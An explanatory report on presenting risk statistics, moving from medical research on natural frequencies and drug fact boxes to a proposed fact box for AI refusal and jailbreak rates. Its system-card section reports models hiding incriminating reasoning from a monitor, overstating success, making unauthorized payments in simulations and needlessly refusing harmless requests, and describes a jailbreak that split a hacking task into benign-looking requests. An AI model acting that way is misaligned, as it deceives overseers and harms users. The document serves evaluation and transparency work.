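The differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance, and most of the improvement had disappeared after a month. The tree group did better after a month among students who had never had a class on test accuracy (75% against 59%), but the formula group did better among those who had taken one and had started with perfect scores (85% against 77%). Both subgroups were small, so these results are only suggestive.

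The trial also made any advantage of the trees hard to detect, because the students were unusually good at the start and the formula video explained its terms with a table of counts, so both groups saw frequencies. With this number of students, the trial could easily have missed a small advantage for either method.

Neither of these studies can separate the effect of teaching from that of practice, which may be large. Pighin, Ghin and Tentori (2026), in *Repeated exposure rivals lightweight training in Bayesian inference*, gave 256 online volunteers in the United Kingdom a series of problems stated in natural frequencies. One group solved the problems without feedback. A second group saw the key words and numbers highlighted and learned after each answer whether it was right. A third group got the same feedback and also watched an animation of the population splitting into branches.

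Before the practice session, 32% to 49% of answers were correct, depending on the group and the question. The range was 54% to 74% immediately afterward and still 54% to 67% eight to ten days later. Neither the highlighting nor the animation was consistently better than practice alone. The later tests reused the original problems, so memory may have helped, but the volunteers also did well on a type of question they had not practiced.

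None of the three groups learned a method for solving the problems, so their results don't show that teaching is useless. Tutorials that do teach a method can work quickly. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, published in August 2026, describes an experiment by Talboy and Schneider with tutorials lasting under ten minutes. About 70% of the people who took one solved at least one problem, compared with just under 55% of those who didn't.

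Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025) describe natural frequencies as the gold standard for a single test but caution that they may be less suitable when a patient has several tests in a row (*Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*).

### Who took part

Results vary widely depending on who is tested, the problem they are given and how their answers are scored. All the figures below come from people who had not yet had training or practice in the study.

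| Study | Participants | Correct with probabilities | Correct with natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffrage and Gigerenzer | 48 physicians, Germany | 10% | 46% |
| Feufel and colleagues | 577 final-year medical students, Germany | 36% | 68% |
| Weber and colleagues | 180 students, mostly future mathematics teachers, Germany | 20% | 36% |
| Pighin and colleagues, 2016, first experiment | 160 online volunteers, US | 0% | 2% |
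| Pighin and colleagues, 2016, second experiment | 104 online volunteers, US | 6% | 16% |
| Pighin and colleagues, 2026 | 256 online volunteers, UK | not tested | 32% to 49% |

None of these studies recruited legislators or reporters. Medical students are good at exams, so their scores probably overstate how well the general public would do. Online volunteers may be a closer match, although Pighin and colleagues note that those in the US seem more knowledgeable than the average American.

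The task also differed from a reporter's, because participants received every number they needed and a clear instruction to work out the answer. A reporter on a deadline may have a single percentage and no base rate, which a better format can't supply, and may not realize that there is anything to calculate.

Reporters and officials also have to explain results to other people, which few of these experiments tested. Böcherer-Linder, Binder and colleagues came closest in *Communicating Conditional Probabilities in Medical Practice* (2022), where they showed 260 medical students six videos of a physician explaining a positive prenatal test. The physician gave the correct probability, 32%, in two videos and a typical wrong one, such as the test's sensitivity of 75%, in the other four. Before any training, one student gave the top rating to a video with a wrong figure and praised it for explaining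 the probabilities "quite simply and clearly".

After about an hour of training in calculating predictive values, students judged the videos better than an untrained group did, and the improvement was still there eight to ten weeks later. These findings were early and lacked final statistics, and a considerable number of students had spotted the wrong figures from the start. Still, the findings suggest that learning to calculate a predictive value also helps people notice when someone else's clear explanation is wrong.

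## What trials show about presenting risks and benefits

A patient deciding whether to take a drug needs to know how likely the benefits and harms are and how much the drug changes those chances, but usually doesn't need to work out a predictive value. Researchers have tested several ways of presenting such figures, mostly by showing different versions to randomly chosen groups and asking what they understood.

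### Relative and absolute risk

In October 1995, the British authorities warned that seven brands of contraceptive pill carried a higher risk of blood clots. Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, recount that news reports and letters to doctors put the increase at 100%. That was the relative increase, which is the increase as a share of the old risk. The risk had gone from about one in 7,000 women to two in 7,000, so the absolute increase, which is the new risk minus the old one, was 0.014 percentage points. The risk of blood clots during pregnancy is higher than either of these risks.

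The Independent reported an official study suggesting that one in 20 users may have stopped taking the pill because of the warnings. Between October 1995 and June 1996, the abortion rate among women aged 15 to 44 rose from 14.5 to 16 per 1,000. That is about ten more abortions per 7,000 women, compared with one more blood clot per 7,000 users of the pills in question, though the two groups of women differ. According to BBC News' *Abortions continue to rise* (1999), abortions in England and Wales rose from 163,600 in 1995 to 177,500 in 1996 and 179,700 in 1997. The Office for National Statistics blamed the scare, but others disagreed.

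The scare is often used to show the harm that relative figures can do, but we can't tell from it how much of the reaction came from the word "doubled". Mansour and Szarewski (1999), in *Social consequences. The 'pill scare'*, point out that the regulator issued its warning before the studies behind it were published, and that many doctors received their letters only after the news had broken, so worried patients may have found that their doctors knew no more than they did. There was also no comparison group of women who heard only about "one more case in 7,000".

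The Cochrane review that favored natural frequencies for diagnostic tests, *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions*, also covered experiments on ways of describing a treatment's effect. Akl, Oxman and colleagues concluded that a relative reduction may seem larger than the same effect given in absolute terms, and is more likely to persuade people.

Schwartz and Woloshin (2013), in *The Drug Facts Box*, give an example from an advertisement, which claimed that the cholesterol drug Lipitor "cuts the risk of stroke by nearly half". Over four years, the risk fell from 2.8% without the drug to 1.5% with it. (Their article accidentally swaps "with" and "without".) The same result can look very different:

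| Format | Effect on strokes over four years |
|---|---|
| Both absolute risks | 2.8% without the drug, 1.5% with it |
| Absolute reduction | 1.3 percentage points |
| Relative reduction | 46% (1.3 ÷ 2.8) |
| Number needed to treat | 77 people take the drug for one to avoid a stroke (1 ÷ 0.013) |

The relative reduction is still useful for estimating the benefit to patients with a different starting risk. If the drug cut risk by the same proportion in a patient whose risk was 20%, that patient's risk would fall by about nine percentage points instead of 1.3. An absolute reduction on its own doesn't show the starting risk, because a fall of 1.3 points could be from 2.8% to 1.5% or from 50% to 48.7%. Readers who are given the risks with and without the drug can work out both reductions.

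### Fact boxes

A fact box is a short table that gives the absolute risk of each benefit and harm with and without the treatment. Schwartz and Woloshin developed a one-page version for prescription drugs, using trial data from US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews. Their box for Abilify, an antipsychotic that doctors may add to an antidepressant, shows that in every 100 patients, the drug gave a clinically important improvement to 11 more than a placebo did and caused severe restlessness in 21 more. An advertisement for Abilify gave no figures for the benefit and listed the restlessness alongside headaches and nausea.

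The placebo column is especially useful for side effects. In the Abilify trials, 25% of patients on the drug had severe restlessness, compared with 4% of those on the placebo. A leaflet that gave only the 25% would lead readers to blame the drug for cases that would have occurred anyway. *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects* reports a randomized survey that tested this and found that alternatives to the standard leaflet, including fact boxes, helped readers understand side effects.

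The best-known evidence for fact boxes comes from two randomized trials that Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch published in 2009. Participants saw advertisements for two drugs with invented names but real data. One group saw a fact box with each advertisement, while the other saw the usual small-print summary. In the first trial, 231 people considered two heartburn drugs, one of them clearly better. In the fact box group, 68% chose the better drug, compared with 31% in the other group.

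The differences in understanding were even larger. Dartmouth Medicine reports that in one trial, 70% of the fact box group and 8% of the comparison group answered correctly about the drugs' benefits. In the other trial, 72% and 9% did. In the comparison group, 65% overestimated a drug's benefit by a factor of ten or more.

These impressive results come from comparing a clear table with the usual summary, which contains no figures for a drug's benefits. The trials therefore show the effect of giving readers the missing numbers in a table, not whether a table works better than a paragraph containing the same numbers. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, reviewed studies that did compare tables with text and found inconsistent results.

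Two later trials, each with 2,944 people, tested details of the box. One was the trial that Gigerenzer said had not tested natural frequencies. In that trial, percentages alone worked as well as percentages combined with counts, and sometimes better, so Schwartz and Woloshin dropped the counts.

The other trial added brief explanations. Of people told that a drug can lower cholesterol without preventing heart attacks, 71% chose a drug shown to reduce heart attacks over one shown only to reduce cholesterol, compared with 59% of those who weren't told. Telling people that less is known about the safety of new drugs raised the share choosing an older, equally effective drug from 34% to 53%. Both groups saw the same numbers, so a clear table doesn't guarantee that readers will know which outcome matters.

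Much of this evidence comes from the inventors of the fact box, and Schwartz and Woloshin disclosed that they owned shares in Informulary, a company they had founded. The choices in the trials were also hypothetical. The FDA has been slow to act on the results. Schwartz and Woloshin complained in 2013 that the agency wanted another three to five years to decide, and in July 2026 *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, which Woloshin co-wrote, still recommended that patients see benefits and harms side by side.

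### Denominators

An accurate percentage can still leave readers unsure what it is a percentage of. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for writers of patient decision aids, criticizes the sentence "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" for this reason. It recommends naming the group and the period: every year, 10% of people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes.

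Writers often try to make a risk more vivid by expressing it as "1 in X", such as 1 in 50 instead of 2%. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) found strong evidence that this format makes the same risk seem larger or more worrying. Sixteen of the findings it reviewed showed the effect, and six did not. *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates* found the effect outside medicine too.

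The evidence on "2 in 100" is less consistent. Ancker and colleagues concluded in their review that people react to it much as they do to 2%. But in an experiment in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, people rated the same risk 11 points higher as "x in 100" than as a percentage, 13 points higher as "x in 1,000" and 30 points higher as "1 in x". Both the review and the experiment found that "1 in x" tends to make a risk seem larger than the other formats.

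"1 in X" also makes comparisons harder, because a larger number means a smaller risk. Few people can see at a glance that the difference between 1 in 40 and 1 in 50 is 1 in 200. Written as 25 and 20 per 1,000, the risks clearly differ by 5 per 1,000. Benda and colleagues found strong evidence that rates per 100 or per 1,000 make such calculations easier than either "1 in X" or percentages do. The fact box trial favored percentages, but its participants mainly had to read numbers from a table, so the better format depends on whether readers have to calculate anything.

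Counts can mislead when their totals differ. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* describes an experiment in which participants were told that 5 of 100 treated patients died, compared with 80 of 800 untreated ones. The drug halved the death rate, from 10% to 5%, but someone who looks only at the 5 and the 80 will think it did far more. Among participants with weak number skills, 71% overestimated the benefit, compared with 25% of those with strong skills. If the totals were reversed, 40 of 800 treated patients and 10 of 100 untreated ones would die, and the same drug could look harmful. A writer can prevent both mistakes by giving every count out of the same total.

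### Icon arrays

An icon array is a grid of small figures, often 100 or 1,000, each standing for one person, with those affected shown in a different color. Showing the affected people within the whole group makes the denominator harder to overlook. In the experiments with unequal totals, adding icon arrays helped people, including those with weak number skills, judge the drug's effect more accurately.

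An array of figures works only if it shows the whole group. Ancker and colleagues found that arrays showing only the affected people change how large a risk seems. A reader who sees just three colored figures can't tell whether they represent 3 in 10 or 3 in 1,000.

It is less clear that icon arrays work better than other graphics. Benda and colleagues found strong evidence that adding graphics to numbers helps readers calculate differences. In one study they reviewed, icon arrays, bar charts and number lines all seemed to work better than pie charts. *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?*, an online survey, found that an array of 100 human figures was the most popular format and the one people most often read correctly. But *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* notes that there is little evidence that arrays are best for people with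 weak number skills. It cites a survey in which people on Medicaid, the US health program for people on low incomes, understood bar graphs better and preferred them.

*Icon arrays reduce concern over COVID-19 vaccine side effects* describes two experiments on a rare side effect of Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine that US health officials had announced. People who saw the tiny risk as an icon array did not become more averse to the vaccine, while others did. Less aversion does not necessarily mean better understanding, and an icon array could also make people too relaxed about a serious risk. Very rare events are also awkward to draw. An array for the 1995 pill warning would need 7,000 figures to show one extra case.

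### Words such as "common" and "rare"

Readers disagree widely about what words for risk mean, even though words seem friendlier than numbers. In 1998, the European Commission recommended a set of labels for side effects in medicine leaflets, each with a defined frequency range. Büchter and colleagues combined ten randomized trials in which some participants saw only a number and others saw a label, which one trial paired with a number. Participants then estimated how likely the side effect was.

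| Label | Official meaning | How much higher estimates were with the label than with a number |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | 10% or more | 32 percentage points |
| Common | 1% to under 10% | 35 percentage points |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to under 1% | 11 percentage points |
| Rare | 0.01% to under 0.1% | 10 percentage points |

A systematic review from October 2026, *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, reports that 120 patients taking statins interpreted "common" as 34.2% and "rare" as 18.0%, on average. Their figure for "rare" is 180 times the highest frequency the term officially covers.

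Numbers reduced the error but did not eliminate it. Patients who saw the numerical equivalent of "rare" still gave an average estimate of 2.1%, more than 20 times the official maximum. In the trials that reported how many people gave the correct probability, only 9% to 50% of those who saw a number did so. Büchter and colleagues suggest that some people struggle with numbers and that others may believe they are more at risk than the average patient.

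People who saw numbers instead of labels were also more satisfied with the information and said they were more willing to take the medicine. Better wording probably wouldn't solve the problem, because patients in a general practice study took even "almost never" to mean 9.9% on average.

Printing the label and the number together is better than printing the label alone. *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* found that people who saw only words gave higher and less accurate estimates than those who saw both. But the number alone may be best, because the one trial in Büchter and colleagues' review that tested a combination suggests that the word may weaken the effect of the number.

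Two groups of British researchers ran all ten of these trials, nearly all with imaginary scenarios. This makes the results consistent, but it is unclear how well they apply in other languages.

### Stating uncertainty

Many experts worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In the first, participants read a single figure for UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only the figure. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 for an estimate of 1,484,000 unemployed people, or a sentence saying that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". They then rated their trust on a seven-point scale:

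| Average trust | Figure only | Figure and range | Figure and sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| In the writers of the report | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range made little difference to trust in the number, but the vague sentence lowered it by one point. Across all four experiments, the range slightly reduced trust in the number and had no clear effect on trust in its source. The pattern held for migration figures, a more divisive subject, whatever people thought about immigration. Adding only the word "estimated" didn't reduce trust, but it didn't make people see the number as uncertain.

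The researchers then ran an experiment on the live BBC News website with 1,531 readers. The article reported that unemployment had risen from 3.8% to 3.9%, and one version added "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Readers of that version saw the figure as less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians behind it about as much as other readers did. The range included the earlier figure of 3.8%, so unemployment might not have risen. In their short survey, the researchers didn't ask whether readers had noticed this.

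Other results suggest that many readers don't take in how wide a range is. Van der Bles and colleagues found that halving or doubling the width made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. A range may preserve trust partly because readers see it as a sign of care and don't think much about what it implies.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught Covid needed hospital care, and some also saw a range of 10% to 34%. The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no clear effect on trust in the source. A vague sentence about uncertainty slightly lowered trust in both. In a second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, a range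 had no clear effect on trust in current or predicted figures for Covid deaths.

Kerr and colleagues mention one exception, a study in which a range around predicted Covid deaths lowered people's general trust in scientists. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, reports that 25% to 49% of participants in earlier studies saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Average trust can therefore stay almost the same even when people react in opposite ways. Kerr and colleagues never found that stating uncertainty increased trust, so the reason to publish a range is that it tells readers more with little loss of trust.

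These experiments covered uncertainty about a number, which a range can express, but not doubts about the evidence behind it, such as whether the test prompts resemble ordinary use. Those doubts usually have to be put into words, and it is unclear whether a specific warning would lower trust as much as the phrase "somewhat higher or lower" did.

### How much the evidence can support

Researchers know much more about how formats change impressions than about how they change decisions. Of the 466 findings that Ancker and colleagues reviewed, 282 were about how large or worrying a risk seemed, and only 67 were about behavior or intentions. Three features had moderate or strong evidence of affecting what people did or planned to do: the "1 in X" format, anecdotes, and describing the same result as a gain or a loss. None of the comparisons in Akl and colleagues' review measured behavior.

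In the two 2025 reviews, "strong" evidence requires at least two credible findings that agree. The rating does not measure the size of the effect. Benda and colleagues found mostly weak or insufficient evidence on comparing two risks, because few studies were similar enough to combine.

Most studies also test people immediately after they read the information. Benda and colleagues could not use the result of one study because people remembered so little after a month, whatever the format. A format that helps someone choose between two drugs on a screen may not help much with a decision weeks later, unless the person still has the table.

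The evidence against some formats is therefore stronger than the evidence for any single replacement. Several research groups have found that "1 in X", relative reductions and vague labels make effects or risks seem larger than other formats do. Fact boxes have the best evidence of improving choices, but it comes mainly from trials in which their inventors asked people to make hypothetical choices. To find out whether fact boxes improve real decisions, researchers would need to give them to some patients but not others and record which drugs each group took.

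## A clearer way to report these rates

Journalists tend to quote the short summaries at the front of a system card. These summaries often use phrases such as "rarely" or "half as many", while the counts behind them are deep in the full document. Rewriting three such statements shows how much of the missing information developers already publish and what they would still have to add.

### Three statements, rewritten

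OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra mentions a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, in which Astra received "roughly half as many flags" for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. That could mean 5 flags instead of 10, or 5,000 instead of 10,000. The full card gives the counts: 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, each out of 54,218 tasks. A clearer version would be:

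> We simulated 54,218 coding tasks from our own staff's work. Our automated monitor flagged serious misbehavior in about 6 of every 10,000 tasks with Astra and 13 of every 10,000 with GPT-5.6 Sol. "Serious" means a reasonable user would not expect the behavior and would strongly object to it. People who checked the flags agreed with (number) of them. The rate in customers' work is (number, or "not known").

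The words in parentheses mark what OpenAI would still have to add. With the counts, a reader can see that serious flags were rare for both models. If the tasks are independent, the 95% ranges are about 4 to 9 per 10,000 for Astra and 11 to 17 per 10,000 for Sol, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The monitor may better explain part of the difference. It judged the models by reading each one's private reasoning, and OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. If the monitor caught all of Sol's serious cases but only half of Astra's, the true counts would be 73 for Sol and 68 for Astra. The phrase "higher-severity" also leaves out milder flags, such as those for overstating success. The monitor raised them in 13.6% of Astra's tasks and 19.5% of Sol's, far more often than most readers would guess from the summary.

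The same overview calls Astra "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios". "Significantly" can mean that a difference is large, or only that chance is an unlikely explanation for it. OpenAI uses the statistical sense elsewhere in the card, where it describes a worse result on hateful content as "not statistically significant". The claim also covers several tests, so one pair of numbers can't replace it. The card supports this much:

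> We tested Astra on difficult conversations, built around cases that our existing models did not yet handle well. For (category), its responses broke our safety policy in (number) of every 1,000 conversations, compared with (number) for GPT-5.6 Sol. We ran the test without the safeguards that surround the model in public use. The rate in ordinary conversations is (number, or "not known").

OpenAI would need to repeat the second sentence for each category of harm, using the safe completion rates in the card's tables.

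A sentence that reports a rate should also state the test conditions, because they can change the comparison. In a neighboring claim, OpenAI writes that Astra is "significantly less likely" than Sol to take harmful actions in simulated workplaces, such as making unauthorized payments. Without OpenAI's rules on when the model must ask for approval, the rates were 34 in 1,000 for Astra and 188 for Sol. With those rules, which users get by default, they were 30 and 80. Astra's improvement over Sol was about three times as large without the rules.

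Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are two names for the same model. In the model's card, Anthropic writes that Mythos 5.1 "rarely over-refused benign requests that discussed sensitive topics". In that part of the card, "Mythos 5.1" means the model on the API with no system prompt, where it refused none of the harmless test prompts. "Fable 5.1" means the model on claude.ai, where it refused 0.34% of them, with a margin of error of 0.06 percentage points. Anthropic doesn't give the number of prompts alongside these results. If the margin is an ordinary 95% interval, the 0.34% is based on between 31,000 and 43,000 responses, though many of them may be to translations of the same prompt.

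Anthropic adds in the same sentence that the model gave undesirable responses to harmful requests "somewhat more often" than recent Claude models. On the API, the rate was 53 in 1,000, compared with 29 for Mythos 5. Many people would call that nearly twice as often, even allowing for Anthropic's strict grading. On claude.ai the rate hardly changed, so a statement for users there could read:

> On claude.ai, the model refused about 3 of every 1,000 harmless requests on sensitive subjects, compared with 6 for Fable 5. We graded its response as harmful for about 5 of every 1,000 clearly harmful requests, the same as for Fable 5. We ran both tests without the classifiers that screen real requests. Those classifiers also block some harmless work. The rate of needless refusals in ordinary use is (number, or "not known").

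Programmers who use the API would need a separate statement with the figures of 0 and 53.

### A fact box for a model

All three rewritten statements need the same few facts, so a developer could put them in a table with fixed rows, like the fact box for a prescription drug. Every number in this example is hypothetical.

| | Harmless requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| What we asked | 4,000 questions on sensitive subjects, such as drugs and self-harm | 1,000 requests for help with serious crimes |
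| How we chose the prompts | Our staff wrote them without looking at either model's answers | Our staff wrote them and added jailbreaks not designed for either model |
| What counts as a failure | The model refuses or avoids the question | The model gives help that would be useful for the crime |
| Failures, new model | 12 in 1,000 | 30 in 1,000 |
| Failures, previous model | 24 in 1,000 | 36 in 1,000 |
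| Tries allowed | One per request | Ten per request, and one success is enough |
| Safeguards | On, as in the public app | On, as in the public app |
| Grading errors | Our staff confirmed every failure. The grading program missed 2 of 100 known refusals | Our staff confirmed every failure. The grading program missed 10 of 100 known cases of harmful help |
| Range of uncertainty | New: 9 to 16. Previous: 20 to 29. Chance is an unlikely explanation | New: 21 to 43. Previous: 26 to 49. The difference may be due to chance |
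| Ordinary use | The model refuses about 1 in 1,000 harmless requests. Of every 100 refusals, about 80 are mistakes | Not known |

The rows with failure counts have the best support from medical trials. Relative reductions such as "half as many" make an effect seem larger, and counts out of different totals mislead people who struggle with numbers. The box therefore gives both models' failures out of 1,000. The previous model provides a comparison, like the placebo column in a drug's fact box. The box covers both kinds of request because a model that refused everything would have no failures in the right-hand column.

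The range of uncertainty keeps readers from mistaking a chance difference for progress. In experiments, giving a numerical range reduced readers' trust only slightly, but many readers didn't seem to take in how wide the range was. The box therefore also gives the conclusion in words. Developers would have to test that wording, because a reader might take "may be due to chance" to mean that the two models are equally safe.

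The rows about the test itself are based on documented misreadings, not trials. They keep readers from mistaking a rate on difficult prompts for the rate on all requests, and from comparing rates measured with different definitions of failure, numbers of tries or safeguards.

Grading errors need a row because extra tries multiply them. With ten independent tries per request, a 1% false positive rate on each try would produce about 96 false successes per 1,000 requests, roughly three times the 30 in the box. Having people check each response graded as a success removes these errors, and there are few enough that checking would not take long. Successes that the program misses are harder to correct. If it missed one in ten successful requests, the true figure would be about 33 in 1,000, still well inside the range.

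The last row prevents two misreadings. Without it, many people would assume that the model refuses 12 in 1,000 harmless requests in everyday use, when the true figure in this example is 1 in 1,000. An employer might also assume that a refused request was probably harmful. Most people can't work out a predictive value even from natural frequencies, so the box states that about 80 of every 100 refusals are mistakes. "Not known" has to be an acceptable entry, because a developer with no estimate might otherwise leave the row out.

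Ten rows are too many for a news story, so a developer could print a sentence above the box for reporters to quote, such as "In ordinary use, the model refuses about 1 in 1,000 harmless requests, but we don't know how often it gives harmful help."

### Reporting standards that already exist

Since 2003, medical researchers have followed a standard called STARD when reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy. Under STARD, they should describe how they recruited patients, what counted as a positive result and which reference test they used to establish who was ill. They should also publish a table that crosses the results of the two tests, and give a confidence interval for the accuracy. A system card that followed STARD would include the four-cell table of refusals and answers.

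*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, lists STARD-AI, a 2025 version of the STARD reporting guideline. STARD-AI is for AI that diagnoses patients, so it doesn't cover tests of chatbot refusals. The audit also introduces its own checklist, VERSIO-AI. Ideally, each field would add this checklist to its existing guideline, and researchers would use it on its own only for evaluations that no guideline covers.

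*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes the closest match for system cards, a standard for reporting tests of whether a model has knowledge that would help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 questions cover much of what the fact box does. Under the standard, a developer should state the number of test questions, show an example, and say whether anyone compared an automatic grader with people or with other graders. The developer should also give the exact model version, the active safeguards, the number of runs and the uncertainty. STREAM doesn't include an over-refusal rate or an estimate for ordinary use, and its first version leaves out red-teaming, in which people try to break a model's safeguards.

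Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) measured how well three developers' reports from spring 2025 matched this standard, in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They counted the criteria that each report met at least partly:

| Report | Criteria met, out of those that applied |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 for one test, 8 of 22 for another |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 for any test |
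| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 for any test |

All three reports missed the same seven criteria, including an example question and a clear statement of what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. These counts are old, since all three reports came out before STREAM. All three researchers also helped write the standard, although they sent their judgments to the companies for comment.

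Two of their examples show how much an omitted detail can change a result. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that asks the model to pick one right answer. When the test's makers used their recommended version, which requires the model to find every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement the easier version had hidden. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was roughly level on the others. The fact box has the same weakness as Google's comparison, because a previous model's score can show that the new model is better without showing whether it is good enough.

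Other recent proposals cover a wider range of tests. *Position* (2026), a paper on fairness in generative models, proposes "Fairness Cards" that would require developers to describe the types of prompt, the graders and their thresholds, and to report refusals separately. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces an online tool that gathers published results and adds warnings about missing information. Its default view, designed for regulators and other non-technical readers, shows what a test measures, the main caveat and whom the test is for. It also replaces a list of missing settings with a plain sentence saying that nobody has documented how testers prompted the model.

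Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of more than 50,000 results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For the typical benchmark, only 10.7% of the documentation fields were filled in. These figures mostly concern results from leaderboards and databases. The most commonly missing setting was the maximum length of an answer, which is important for repeating a test but matters very little to a reporter.

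In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) scored the documentation of 50 models. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers fell below 60%, with some of the largest gaps in deception, hallucination and child safety. Anthropic could score this high despite the low STREAM count for Opus 4 because the Atlas covers a model's whole documentation, while STREAM checks for the details of individual tests. A model card can therefore cover every important topic and still omit the details readers need to interpret a refusal rate.

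A new standard may not be necessary. McCaslin and colleagues think STREAM would be fairly easy to extend to other subjects, and it already comes with a three-page template. A developer could put the fact box at the front of that template and keep the technical detail after it.

### Where the medical comparison breaks down

Unlike diseases, attackers study a test and look for ways around it. A new jailbreak shared online can make a published rate out of date within a day. Attackers can also avoid the kind of failure that the test counts. When Trajectory Labs attacked Fable 5.1 for Anthropic, it reported 11 possible jailbreaks. In ten of them, the testers split a hacking task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and Anthropic's policy allows such requests. Four of these ten sessions ended with a working exploit, though a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic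 expects that weaker models could have done about as well alone. Whether or not that is true, a count of failures per 1,000 requests would show no failures in these ten sessions.

Putting a date on the box and stating whether attackers could adapt would help, but the jailbreak figure would still describe past attacks rather than predict future ones. Over-refusal is much closer to the medical case, because people with harmless requests may rephrase them after a refusal but aren't searching for the model's weak points.

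A diagnostic study also needs a reference, such as a biopsy, to establish who is ill. Pathologists sometimes disagree about a biopsy, but AI developers each set their own standard for what counts as harmful. One of the 11 jailbreaks that Trajectory Labs reported consisted of finding and fixing a security flaw, which Anthropic did not consider a jailbreak. Policies also change between models. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, which Fable 5's safeguards blocked, so a refusal that was correct for Fable 5 would be a mistake for Fable 5.1.

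A developer can deal with this in its own fact box by grading both models under the same policy. Comparisons between companies are harder because two boxes with identical rows could still count different things as harm. Readers would also be more tempted to compare the boxes because they looked alike. A fair comparison would require the companies to use the same prompts and grading rules.

A developer can estimate needless refusals without knowing or disclosing the base rate, by having people read a sample of refused requests. Suppose the model refuses 125 of 100,000 requests, and the readers judge 80% of the sampled refusals to be mistakes. That gives an estimated 100 needless refusals per 100,000 requests, or 1 in 1,000, as in the box. This method doesn't show how many harmful requests the model answers, and outsiders would have to trust the developer's account of the sample.

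Publishing failures by topic could show attackers where to aim, but for most subjects the added risk is probably small, since attackers can find a weak topic by trying a few. Anthropic already names illegal drugs, disordered eating and targeted violence as the areas where Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5. Developers have more reason for caution with biological weapons, and could publish one total for that whole field. McCaslin and colleagues suggest leaving sensitive details out of the public report and giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, which would confirm in the report that it had seen them.

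The most serious difference is that developers grade their own models. The figures in the original drug fact boxes came from a regulator's review of the trial data, but no regulator checks the counts in a system card. In one of Anthropic's hacking tests, the model had to turn known software flaws into working attacks, and the same model even judged whether each attack had used the intended flaw.

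Independent checks are also uncommon. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model and benchmark combinations in their collection had results from only one party. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Differences in test settings could explain many of these gaps, so the gaps aren't evidence of dishonesty.

A clear table would make a wrong number more convincing, so the box should list who ran and graded the test, as the hypothetical one does with "our staff". An outside group could also repeat the test on a sample of the prompts. Without such a check, the box only helps people understand what a developer claims and gives them no reason to believe it.

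### Testing the box on readers

Some researchers have already shown short AI labels to users. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) reports a study of a card that summarizes the risks and benefits of an AI system, such as a license plate detector. Some participants found the cards too simplistic. One compliance expert said that the card "did not provide a full explanation of some of the material presented". Reuel and colleagues got mostly favorable comments from the people they interviewed, one of whom called the time saved "huge". They have yet to run systematic tests with users.

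Favorable comments show only that people like a format, which may still mislead them. Neither project tested whether readers interpret a refusal or jailbreak rate correctly. Testing that would take a randomized trial.

The trial should recruit the people who use these figures, including reporters, legislative staff and software buyers, along with members of the public. Within each group, researchers would randomly assign people to one of three descriptions of the same invented model:

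- a typical summary sentence, such as "the new model rarely refuses harmless requests and is significantly safer"
- a paragraph containing every fact in the box
- the box itself

The version that gives the same numbers in a paragraph is essential, because the original trials of drug fact boxes didn't include one. Using an invented model keeps people's opinions of OpenAI or Anthropic from affecting their answers.

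Participants would then answer questions such as these, with "can't tell" always available:

| Question | Right answer for the hypothetical box |
|---|---|
| In ordinary use, how many of 1,000 harmless requests does the model refuse? | About 1 |
| The model refused an employee's request. Was the request probably harmful? | No |
| Is the new model harder to jailbreak than the previous one? | Can't tell |
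| In ordinary use, how many of 1,000 harmful requests get harmful help? | Can't tell |
| Another company reports 10 failures in 1,000 with one try each. Is its model safer? | Can't tell |

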